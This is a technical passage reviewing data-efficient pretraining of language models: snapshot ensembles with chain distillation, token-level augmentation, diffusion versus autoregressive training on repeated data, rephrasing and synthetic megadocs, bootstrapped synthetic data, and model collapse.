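The first is a cyclic schedule, in which each cycle lasts two epochs. During a cycle, the learning rate starts high and falls to 8% of its peak, while the weight decay rises from 70% to 100% of its peak. Each cycle ends by saving a copy of the model, called a snapshot. The high learning rate at the start of the next cycle then moves the model away from that solution, so the following snapshot is somewhat different. In the main experiment, two runs of 64 cycles produced a total of 128 snapshots in 256 epochs.

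The second part is chain distillation. After eight cycles, each new snapshot learns from the real text and from the snapshot before it. The loss is

L = (1 − α)·L_text + α·T²·KL(previous snapshot ‖ new snapshot)

L_text is the usual loss on the corpus (plus a small extra term for predicting one token further ahead). KL measures how far the new snapshot's probabilities are from the previous snapshot's. T, set to 1.2, evens out both sets of probabilities a little, so that unlikely tokens count for more. With α = 0.45, slightly less than half of the weight goes to the previous snapshot. Unlike the student models of Kim and colleagues, each new snapshot is trained on its teacher's full probabilities and starts from a slightly perturbed copy of its teacher's parameters. Chain distillation makes consecutive snapshots more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging, but it improves each snapshot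 by more than enough to compensate. Without it, the final loss was 3.028 instead of 3.003.

The third part is choosing how much weight each snapshot gets. Mandal and colleagues set aside about 132,000 tokens and searched for the weights that minimize the loss of the averaged probabilities on those tokens. To use only eight snapshots, they kept the eight with the largest weights. Only two of those were among the eight best individual snapshots. The other six were worse on their own but corrected errors that the rest shared.

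For comparison, Mandal and colleagues trained eight independent models for 32 epochs each, also 256 epochs in total, and averaged them equally. This ensemble had a loss of 3.048. Their method matched it after 56 epochs, or after 67 when limited to eight snapshots. A larger version with five runs and 960 total epochs reached a loss of 2.987.

Ensembles need many epochs of training in total. With four epochs, one model trained for all four had a loss of 3.365, while an ensemble of four models trained for one epoch each had a loss of 3.687. Even with 256 epochs, eight models trained for 32 epochs each beat sixteen trained for 16. The best of these four-epoch options, with a loss of 3.326, was to train one model for three epochs and take four snapshots during the last.

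### What is the 12.9 measured against?

Mandal and colleagues report a data efficiency multiplier of 12.9, more than twice the 5.17 of Kim and colleagues. Their multiplier is higher largely because they compare against a weaker baseline, nanochat. This is an openly available training recipe that Q Labs describes as a one-epoch baseline. Q Labs ran it on 100 million to 2 billion tokens, kept the best of three model sizes for each amount, and joined the losses with straight lines. The resulting curve reaches a loss of 2.987 at 1.29 billion tokens, which is 12.9 times the 100 million in the corpus.

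On 100 million tokens, nanochat has a loss of 4.73, so almost any careful recipe gets a high multiplier. The table places several results on the same curve. The last three multipliers are from the paper, and the others come from the same interpolation.

| Recipe on 100 million tokens | Loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.8-billion-parameter model, one epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| The same model, four epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
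| Best single model in the one-hour track | 3.195 | 6.1 |
| Eight independent models, 256 epochs in total | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 epochs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A single well-designed model reaches a multiplier of about 6, compared with the full 12.9. The ordinary ensemble reaches 10, the figure Q Labs announced in March for an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. The new method multiplies that by 1.2 with the same number of epochs and by 1.3 with almost four times as many. Nanochat's curve is nearly flat at this level, so a difference of 0.01 in loss changes the multiplier by about 0.5.

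Kim and colleagues used a baseline that already repeated its text an optimal number of times, so the 12.9 and 5.17 figures can't be compared directly. No one has run the q0 ensemble's strongest competitor, the eight independent models, on more than 100 million tokens. Doing so would show how much text the q0 ensemble saves relative to ordinary averaging.

On the three benchmarks that Kim and colleagues also used, average accuracy was 64.4% for the independent models, 65.7% for q0 at equal epochs and 66.0% for the larger version. The paper converts these figures into multipliers of 12.2, 14.2 and 16.0. But the standard error on each benchmark is about one percentage point, and nanochat's average accuracy did not rise between 1 billion and 1.2 billion tokens. Validation loss is therefore better evidence of the savings.

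## Can text be augmented by corrupting or reordering it?

Distillation supplements a small corpus with text that other models have generated. Mirroring a photograph creates an extra training example without a second model, but an equally safe change is hard to find for text. Replacing "doctor" with "surgeon" may make a sentence false. Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) warn in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* that deleting words or swapping in synonyms can damage both grammar and meaning.

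Varying how the text is split into tokens is safer. A tokeniser builds tokens by repeatedly merging letters and fragments into longer pieces, and it normally splits a word the same way every time, say "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness". BPE dropout skips some merges at random, so the model sometimes gets "un", "happi" and "ness". Visser and colleagues skipped 5% of the merges while pretraining BERT models on up to about a gigabyte of text. The models did better on later tasks, especially when pretraining text or labelled examples for the task were scarce. These tasks were classification and finding names in text, so the results don't measure how much the method lowers the loss of a model that predicts the next token.

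Another option is to damage or remove parts of the context while still training the model to predict the original words.

### One sentence, several exercises

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared several such changes. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends for that size. If each word is one token, "The dog chased the red ball" gives these exercises:

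| Method | What the model reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | The dog chased the red | dog chased the red ball |
| Random replacement | The dog violin the red | dog chased the red ball |
| Masking | The dog (blank) the red | dog chased the red ball |
| Reversal | ball red the chased dog | red the chased dog The |
| Fill-in-the-middle | The dog / red ball / chased | dog / red ball / chased the |
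| Offset of two | The dog chased the | chased the red ball |

With random replacement, the model still has to predict "chased" after "The dog", and then "the" after "The dog violin", so it can't rely too heavily on any single word. Fill-in-the-middle moves the middle of a passage to the end, so the model predicts it from both the beginning and the end of the passage. The slashes stand for markers that separate the parts. In offset prediction, the model skips one or more words and predicts a later one.

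The changes apply only during training, and all models were tested on intact text, predicting the next token from left to right. Most runs lasted 100 epochs, but Chen and colleagues extended those whose validation loss had not yet begun to rise.

| Training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.015 | 16 |
| Fill-in-the-middle for half the passages | 3.947 | 16 |
| Masking 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
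| Reversing half the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Offsets of one to five, mostly one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replacing 15% of tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replacing 15%, with offsets | 3.995 | 44 |
| Reversal with offsets | 3.841 | 44 |
| Replacing 5%, with reversal and offsets | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking. Chen and colleagues suggest that a blank shows the model that a word is missing, whereas the model has to infer from context that a random word such as "violin" is wrong. Blanks also never appear in ordinary text.

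Offset prediction helped only when the targets stayed close to the next token. In the best version, the probability of an offset fell exponentially with its length, so about 64% of passages had an offset of one. Choosing offsets of one and two with equal probability worked nearly as well, with a lowest loss of 3.890. When all five offsets were equally likely, the lowest loss was 4.016, no better than without augmentation.

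Fill-in-the-middle would give a small gain to a developer who stops training at the best epoch. The model's lowest loss was 0.07 below the baseline's, about the same as when Chen and colleagues reversed a quarter of the passages. Their conclusion that fill-in-the-middle has essentially no benefit is therefore a little harsh. They based it on the model beginning to overfit as early as the baseline and being worse than it by epoch 40.

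### When the methods interfere

Replacing 15% of tokens and predicting at an offset each lowered the loss by about 0.15 or more, but together they lowered it by only 0.02. This is probably because a word several places ahead is already hard to predict, and the noise removes some of the few clues to it. Reversal leaves every word intact, and it combined well with offsets. With the noise reduced to 5%, combining all three methods gave the best result.

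Part of the interference came from the constant learning rate used in these comparisons. When Chen and colleagues added a final phase that lowered the learning rate to zero, the loss of the model with 15% noise and offsets dropped from 3.995 to 3.909. The other models they tested this way improved by at most 0.017. The best combination finished at a loss of 3.792 and the baseline at 4.000.

The benchmark scores add little evidence. Average accuracy on five tests was 41.0% for the baseline and between 41.2% and 43.3% for the augmented models. Most of the best model's lead came from COPA, a test of cause and effect, where it scored 60% and the baseline scored 50%. Averaged over the other four tests, no augmented model beat the baseline by more than about one point, and one did slightly worse.

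A more serious limitation is that the baseline had almost no protection against overfitting. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033 and a learning rate of 0.0006, and an epoch took only 72 steps. With these settings, a weight that no other text reinforces would keep 99.9% of its size between the times the model trains on the same passage, compared with 2 to 15% in Kim and colleagues' tuned runs. Stronger weight decay might therefore have given some of the same improvement as augmentation.

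### How random tokens restrain a model

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, explain the effect of noise with a model that predicts each word only from the word before it. When this model reads "Geneva" during training, the word may be genuine or a random replacement. If it is genuine, the model should predict what usually follows "Geneva". If it is random, the best guess is the average frequency of each word in the corpus. The best prediction is therefore a mixture:

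Q = αP + (1 − α)π

P is the distribution of words after a genuine "Geneva", π is the average distribution, and α is the probability that "Geneva" is genuine. Suppose we replace 15% of words with words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For a word of average frequency, α is 85%. For a word a third as common, α is about 65%, because a larger share of its appearances are random replacements.

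A model that has seen "convention" after both occurrences of "Geneva" will now give it a probability of about 85% or less, instead of nearly 100%. The noise weakens predictions most after rare words, where a small corpus contains the most coincidences. But it also weakens true patterns, so it adds some bias while lowering the variance.

The bias from corrupting text is present from the start of training, but the benefit appears only once the model starts to overfit. Shin and Kim saw this in 336-million-parameter models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean or Japanese web text. When they trained for two epochs, replacing 15% of tokens raised the loss by 0.06. When they used the best of five training lengths for each method, replacing tokens lowered the loss by 0.16 on Korean and 0.08 on Japanese, although the Korean figure varied a lot between runs.

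When training ran for about 22 epochs, far past the best stopping point, the noise cut the later rise in loss by more than a third. The models still memorised their training text. On an artificial language, those trained with noise reproduced more of their training passages word for word than those trained without it, but their loss on new text rose less.

Noise reduced the minimum loss by less in larger models. On Korean web text, in runs with a constant learning rate, the reduction was 0.15 for a model with 134 million parameters and 0.06 for one with 336 million. Noise made the results worse on one of the ten corpora tested, a set of census records written in a fixed template. The next token in such records is often nearly certain, so making the model less confident has little benefit.

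### Diffusion language models

Some models go further and train only on masked text. A diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens from the context on both sides. For each passage, training goes as follows:

1. Choose a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with probability r.
3. Predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and divide the loss by r so that lightly masked passages, which have few tokens to predict, also count.

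A diffusion model generates text by starting with a fully masked passage and filling it in over several steps. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token only from those before it, so a passage of L tokens gives it the same L predictions to make in every epoch. A diffusion model can be trained on the same passage with 2^L different sets of tokens masked.

This variety makes training less efficient when fresh text is plentiful. Earlier researchers found that a diffusion model trained in a single pass through the data needed about 16 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Two papers in 2025 reported that diffusion models do better than autoregressive ones when the text is repeated often enough.

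Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, with no sign yet of overfitting.

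They also fitted Muennighoff's formula for the value of repeated text. The constant R* was about 494 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. At those values, training for 100 epochs is worth as much as training once on fresh text 91 times the size of the dataset for a diffusion model, and 31 times for an autoregressive one. The autoregressive fit is weaker because the formula can't represent a loss that falls and then rises.

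Each time the number of unique training tokens doubles, a diffusion model needs about 4.5 times as much compute to overtake an autoregressive model, according to a law fitted by Prabhudesai and colleagues. They tested the law's prediction by training a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion model on 500 million tokens for 130 epochs, and it beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks.

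Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, worked at a larger scale, training 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones on the smallest corpora, but had not done so on the larger ones by the end of training. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well on benchmarks as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion, and they base their claim of a more than threefold gain in data efficiency on this result.

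In the longest of these experiments, a diffusion model was trained for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, and the autoregressive model scored 41%. On the exam questions in MMLU, they scored 33% and 29%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ni and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code. The diffusion model again finished with higher scores, though on two of the four coding tests it took the lead only near the end of training. They estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach their best results. Diffusion models also overfit when trained for enough epochs.

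### Is it the order or the masking?

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to diffusion models learning to predict tokens in many different orders, while autoregressive models learn only one. To test this, they trained 278-million-parameter autoregressive models on text in left-to-right order and in several other fixed orders chosen at random. The more orders they used, the lower the loss. With 16 orders, an autoregressive model came close to diffusion after 100 epochs. Hiding some input tokens from autoregressive models, or dropping 25% or more of their attention weights, didn't lower the loss.

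Masking did help in two other studies. Ni and colleagues found that masking 10% of the input improved autoregressive models, though not enough to match diffusion models. Gao and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on the same kind of masked text as a diffusion model, with a random masking rate for each passage. Both models averaged 48% on six benchmarks, compared with 47% for ordinary autoregressive training, so masking accounted for nearly all of diffusion's advantage in that experiment.

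But stronger weight decay or dropout had raised the autoregressive score further, to 50% and 51%, without any masking. Diffusion may therefore have been winning mainly because the autoregressive models lacked regularisation. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. At their learning rate, this shrinks a weight that gradient updates don't maintain by less than 0.4% in each epoch on 100 million tokens.

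### Diffusion with stronger weight decay

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with weak and strong weight decay. The weak setting was 0.1, and the strong one was the value that worked best for an autoregressive model of the same size. The table gives validation losses.

| Parameters | Autoregressive, weak decay | Diffusion, weak decay | Autoregressive, strong decay | Diffusion, strong decay |
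|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

With weak weight decay, diffusion was clearly better at every size. Strong decay improved both kinds of model, but it helped the autoregressive ones so much more that they moved slightly ahead. They also needed only 16 or 32 epochs, while the diffusion models trained for 500 or 800. But Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of epochs together with weight decay only for the autoregressive models. The diffusion models kept Prabhudesai and colleagues' other settings, and full tuning might have lowered their loss further.

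The small gaps in the last two columns are also hard to interpret because the reported diffusion loss is an upper bound, so the true loss may be lower. An autoregressive model's loss is computed directly from the probability it gives to the text. A diffusion model can fill in a passage in many orders, and the probability it gives to the passage depends on the order. Suppose it gives a phrase a probability of 4% in one order and 16% in another. If it uses each order with equal probability, it will write the phrase 10% of the time, which corresponds to a loss of 2.30. The diffusion loss instead averages the losses for the two orders, 3.22 and 1.83, which gives 2.53.

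In practice, diffusion models usually fill in the token they are most confident about, then the next, rather than choosing the order at random. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact loss for this order in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. With this loss, the compute that diffusion needed in a single pass fell from 17.8 to 12.8 times that of autoregressive training, without any change to the trained models. Newer designs, which write short blocks from left to right and use diffusion within each block, reduced it to between 3.0 and 7.8 times, depending on block length.

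The fitted curves of Wang and colleagues imply that exact scoring lowers the loss by about 0.05. A correction of that size would nearly close the gap between 3.48 and 3.42 for the 257-million-parameter models and put diffusion ahead at 664 million. The correction may be different for Xu's models, because Wang and colleagues trained on fresh text. Still, neither method clearly wins with strong decay, and the autoregressive models take much less compute to train. With weak decay, diffusion is already ahead, and exact scoring would only increase its lead.

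### Adding masked text to ordinary training

If strong weight decay explains most of the difference between the two kinds of model, masking might still add something to it. Xu and colleagues tested this with masked-input regularisation, which trains an autoregressive model on two copies of each passage. One copy is intact and the other has some tokens masked. In both cases the model predicts the original next tokens, and the total loss is

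L(x) + λL(masked x)

The masking rate for each passage's masked copy was chosen at random between 0 and 50%. The weight λ was 0.4, so the intact text counted for more than the masked copy. The finished model works like any other autoregressive model. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as the baseline's, but using that extra computation for more epochs would not have helped the baseline, because its number of epochs was already tuned.

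Masking helped large models more than small ones. On 100 million tokens, it lowered the average loss by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, from 3.347 to 3.317. It helped with all five random seeds at every size. The baseline already used strong weight decay and 10% dropout, so masking provides a benefit that these two methods don't. On a corpus of mostly computer code, with the same settings, it lowered the loss by between 0.008 and 0.020.

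Much of the improvement was in predicting words that followed unusual text, such as a rare name, a mixture of scripts or a badly formatted web page. The words themselves were often common ones like "and" or "of". This fits the idea that masking makes a model depend less on accidental details of the context.

Xu and colleagues estimate that, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, the baseline would need 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text to match the method. The estimate is for models of unlimited size and uses the SoftQ law for the baseline and separate fitted curves for the masked models. On the SoftQ curve, a multiplier of 1.3 corresponds to a drop in loss of 0.08 or 0.09, about three times the gain they measured at 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. A drop of 0.03 would be equivalent to only about 1.1 times as much text. The estimate of 1.3 therefore depends on the gain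 continuing to grow in models larger than any they trained.

The benchmark results are inconclusive. The largest improvement at 1.4 billion parameters was 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the baseline scored 45% on it, which is worse than guessing. No other accuracy score changed by more than about two points.

Xu's results also suggest that stronger weight decay would remove most of the gain from masking in Chen's experiments, at least for models of about 150 million parameters. Masking 15% of tokens lowered the loss of Chen's 150-million-parameter model by 0.105. In a 140-million-parameter model with tuned weight decay, masked-input regularisation lowered the loss by only 0.003 in the one run Xu and colleagues list for that size. The two methods and corpora differ somewhat. Random replacement may add more to the benefit of weight decay. Shin and Kim found that it still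 removed much of the late rise in loss under stronger weight decay, although this is weak evidence about the lowest loss a developer could reach. There is no comparable test with tuned weight decay for reversal and offset prediction, which gave Chen's best combination much of its advantage.

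## Can a corpus be enlarged by rewriting it?

Developers can have a language model rewrite a whole passage in different words while keeping its content, instead of swapping or deleting single words. Researchers call this rephrasing. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, an Nvidia lecture (Tramel, 2026), gives the example of a sentence about California generating "about 285 TWh of electricity" in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The rephrased version has "roughly 285 terawatt-hours" and a solar share of close to 20%. Like back-translation, rephrasing produces paraphrases, but the model can also change a text's order, length and format.

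### Rephrasing the web

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for pretraining. They had Mistral-7B, an openly available chat model, rewrite C4, a noisy collection of web pages, in four styles: in language simple enough for a toddler, in the manner of Wikipedia, in terse and difficult prose, and as questions and answers. Mistral tended to drop information from long passages, so they gave it at most 300 tokens at a time. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, keeping the originals so that the models would still cope with typos and untidy pages.

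Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens in total. With 85 billion tokens of original text, the average score on eight general tests was 47.4%. Doubling the original text to 170 billion tokens gave a score of 47.3%, while adding rewrites to the 85 billion gave 49.4%. Maini and colleagues estimate that rewriting cut training time by about a factor of three. In a smaller comparison, replacing words with synonyms or deleting words was much less effective than rewriting.

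However, the rewrites made the models slightly worse at predicting C4 itself, by up to one point of perplexity. The improvements in perplexity were on other collections, such as scientific papers and forum posts. So the experiment showed that rewritten text can be more useful than raw web text for some purposes, but it did not show that rewritten text can substitute for additional text of the original kind.

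Rewriting also takes computation. Producing 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, more than twice what it took to train one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. The proportion is much lower when training larger models. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Tramel calculates that rewriting 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model adds about 15% to the computation needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens. Rewriting can be a better use of computation than repeating the best text for longer. *RePro* (2025) reports a comparison in which a 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten text beat one that used the whole computing budget for four epochs of the best original text.

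### What developers disclose

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its model, describes rewriting factual text with prompts that ask for different styles and perspectives. Long documents are rewritten in pieces, with the earlier output provided as context so that the pieces fit together. A separate check compares the meaning of each rewrite with its source. Moonshot also turned mathematical documents into study notes and translated some of them from other languages into English. It rewrote each collection of factual text at most twice, but doesn't say how many of the 15.5 trillion training tokens were rewritten.

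*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the generated text went into that mixture, it made up about two-fifths of it. The evidence that this helped is the finished models' benchmark scores, which don't isolate the effect of rewriting from that of the rest of the training recipe.

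Other developers disclose less. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) lists altered web pages among its "semi-synthetic" data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) accompanies two released datasets, of 4.46 and 8.37 terabytes, that contain rewrites alongside other material. The Laguna developers found that their first, hand-designed mixture repeated the most valuable text too often, so they used rewriting and less strict filtering to add variety. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), they trained on over 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones.

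That pool includes generated text, so a developer's count of unique tokens no longer measures how much human writing went into a model. Rewriting a page adds unique tokens to the corpus but no new source. Maini and colleagues therefore counted only the original tokens when comparing corpora, and a data efficiency multiplier should be calculated the same way.

### Why would restating a fact help?

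Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "Born in Warsaw in 1867, Marie Curie moved to Paris at 24." An autoregressive model reads the birthplace before the name, so this sentence never trains it to produce "Warsaw" when asked about Marie Curie. Repeating the sentence for more epochs doesn't change that, but adding a rewrite that begins "Marie Curie was born in" does. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem in experiments with invented biographies. Models that had read each biography in only one form could often recite it but not answer questions about it, and training on varied versions largely solved this. EntiGraph, a related method, has a language model list the people and things in a document and then write about how they are connected.

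Moonshot tested the effect on an early version of K2, using Wikipedia text and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Epochs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

Ten different rewrites beat one rewrite repeated ten times by only 1.5 points. Most of the improvement came from replacing the original with a single rewrite. The early K2 may already have trained on Wikipedia, in which case one rewrite would have given it a second version of each fact. The rewrites may also have been easier to learn from, or the rewriter may have added facts of its own.

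A faithful rewrite can't give a model any information about the world that the source left out. Maini and colleagues conclude that their method speeds up learning but doesn't impart new knowledge. Their results are inconclusive on this point, because the average score on tests of specialised knowledge rose by 2.4 points, slightly more than on the general tests. The largest single improvement was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0% and one trained on the same amount of original text scored 34.1%. The paper suggests that Mistral corrected misconceptions while rewriting. If so, the new model learned something the original pages didn't contain.

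Maini and colleagues looked for such leakage by comparing 1,000 passages with their rewrites, and found that the meanings were similar by an automatic measure. This comparison would catch a change of subject but could easily miss a corrected date or an added name.

### Joining rewrites into megadocs

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting can substitute for having more text of the original kind, in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. As in their work on regularisation and ensembles, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text. They then measured the loss on other text from the same source. Without rewriting, but with well-tuned weight decay and number of epochs, the loss was 3.55.

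Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, rewrote each of the 164,000 documents as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times. The originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708, so 32 rewrites of every document come to about 3.7 billion tokens.

The model trained on two streams of text. One held only the originals, and the other held the rewrites and one copy of each original, in random order. Kim and colleagues tuned the proportions along with the other settings. With 32 rewrites, the best mixture drew three-quarters of its tokens from the second stream. The model went through the first stream 16 times and trained on about 12.8 billion tokens in total. The loss fell steadily as they added rewrites, then levelled off at about 3.41.

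Shuffling discards the information that 32 of the documents are versions of the same page. Kim and colleagues therefore tried two ways of turning each group into one long document, which they call a megadoc.

Stitching puts all the rewrites of a page one after another, followed by the original, which worked better than putting the original first. Kim and colleagues suspect that recovering a detailed page from a vaguer rewrite teaches the model more than the reverse. With 32 rewrites, a megadoc is about 24,000 tokens long, but the model can read only 4,096 at a time, or about a sixth of it.

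The other method lengthens the original page by inserting text into it. For 32 insertions, a program cuts the page into 33 equal pieces. At each cut, Llama reads the text before and after it and writes a rationale of about 424 tokens explaining how the second part follows from the first. The model then trains on the page with all the rationales inserted.

| Training text, with 32 generations per document | Loss | Multiplier | Gain in benchmark accuracy |
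|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 3.55 | 1 | |
| Shuffled rewrites | 3.41 | 1.48 | 5% |
| Stitched rewrites | 3.37 | 1.64 | 6% |
| Inserted rationales | 3.34 | 1.80 | 9% |

(The last two losses are calculated from the multipliers.) The multipliers here are relative to a baseline that is already well regularised, whereas the group's earlier multipliers of 2.29 and 5.17 were relative to the standard recipe. On the same curve, the multipliers relative to the standard recipe are about 2.4 for shuffled rewrites and 3.0 for rationales.

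Megadocs helped most with long texts. On computer science papers, stitching lowered the loss by 0.14 more than shuffled rewrites did, and rationales lowered it by 0.19 more. But megadocs also helped on web pages of at most 621 tokens.

Part of the advantage comes from longer training. With 32 generations, both kinds of megadoc did best with 32 epochs of the originals and 90% of tokens from the other stream, which takes five times as many training steps as the best settings for shuffled rewrites. When Kim and colleagues trained on megadocs with the settings that were best for shuffled rewrites, megadocs were still better, but their lead no longer grew with the number of generations. 32 epochs and 90% were the highest values they tried, so the best megadoc results might improve with more training.

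### Is the gain borrowed from the rewriter?

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on trillions of tokens, at least ten thousand times as many as the corpus it rewrote contains. If a page mentions a battle without its date, Llama may add the date. The new model would then learn from Llama's training text, and the multiplier would wrongly count this as better use of the 200 million tokens. This objection applies most to inserted rationales, because Kim and colleagues explicitly prompt Llama for "any missing background knowledge". They acknowledge being more worried about this method than about rephrasing. They used an outside model because one trained on 200 million tokens can't follow instructions well enough to rewrite anything.

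They give several reasons to think that borrowing isn't the main explanation. One is that each method lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by at least 0.06 more than it lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on the same material. If rewrites helped only because the student was so much weaker than Llama, the stronger model should have gained less. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because Xu and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from additional text in general. We would therefore also expect a larger gain if the rewrites contained additional information.

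An earlier experiment, in which Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text for its own training, provides a better argument. The corpus was a set of articles totaling only 1.3 million tokens, and the model was tested with comprehension questions. Training on the articles repeatedly raised accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of Llama's own rewrites raised it by 16.6%. The model that wrote the rewrites started with the same knowledge as the model trained on them, so the rewrites must have helped Llama learn the content of the articles. But the test measured recall of a small set of articles, and Llama had learned how to rewrite from a vast corpus. Rewrites by the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama helped little and sometimes did harm.

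Using a larger model to rewrite text also stops helping at some point. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was better for training than text from the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one brought no further improvement, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. The largest model knows far more, so if rewriting helped mainly by adding facts the rewriter knew, its rewrites should have been the best. However, the 8-billion-parameter model may already have known most of what the small models trained on the rewrites could absorb.

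The ensemble results can support either side. Self-distillation didn't lower the limit that ensembles approach (3.32, compared with 3.31 without it), while rewriting and megadocs each lowered it by at least 0.12. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that rewriting does something different from averaging. It does, but bringing in outside information would also lower the limit.

In their earlier work, which used no outside model, a student distilled from an ensemble reached a loss of 3.36. This is slightly lower than the loss with shuffled or stitched rewrites by Llama, but the comparison is inexact because the two papers used different samples of the web.

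### Training the generator on the same corpus

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, removed the outside writer altogether. Their generator learns from the same corpus as the final model:

1. Train a 3-billion-parameter model on the corpus in the usual way.
2. Search the corpus for pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
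3. Train the model further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
4. Give it documents from the corpus and have it write a new, related document for each.
5. Train a fresh model on the original and generated documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of the connections between documents. To write a related document, the generator has to infer the original's subject and what else people write on that subject. Training on the new documents can teach a model what the generator inferred, without adding information from outside the corpus.

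Yang and colleagues compared this with repeating the same text and with using much more unique text. In the smaller experiment, every model trained on 200 billion tokens. The repetition baseline made 20 passes through 10 billion unique tokens and averaged 47.7% accuracy on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with 75 billion generated tokens raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while using 200 billion unique tokens raised it by 5.5. The method therefore achieved 42% of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique text. Because accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that is roughly the improvement expected from about 3.5 times as much unique text.

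In the larger experiment, with 50 billion unique tokens and a trillion training tokens, the gain was 0.8 points out of a possible 1.7. The effect on perplexity was much smaller. On a collection of general web text, generated documents gave about half the possible improvement in the first experiment and only a sixth in the second. All runs used the same training settings, so a repetition baseline with better-tuned regularisation might have been harder to beat.

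The generated documents aren't faithful rewrites. One page in the corpus says the baristas at Café Lestat, a San Diego coffee house, can't make a good espresso, but a document generated from it calls them amazing. Automated checks found factual errors in 15% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents. Errors were rarer when the generator had a larger corpus, which suggests that a method relying on the corpus alone works better when the corpus is already large.

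### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about generated text in *Nature* in 2024. They studied what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before it, and called the result model collapse. In Tramel's summary of their findings, rare content disappears and the outputs become more and more alike.

It can happen even if no model makes a mistake. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and only one mentions a certain village. A perfect model of this corpus would mention the village in one of every 1,000 documents it writes.

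1. The model writes 1,000 documents to replace the corpus. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.
2. The next model trains only on these documents. If the village is missing, the model can't know about it, and neither can any later one.
3. If the village is still there, it runs a similar risk in the next round.

After five rounds, about 73% of the facts that started with a single mention will have disappeared. Facts found in hundreds of documents will survive, so the facts that remain are increasingly those that were already common.

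Collapse depends on throwing away the original text, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse doesn't occur if the real data stays in the training data. Every later model can then still train on the document about the village.

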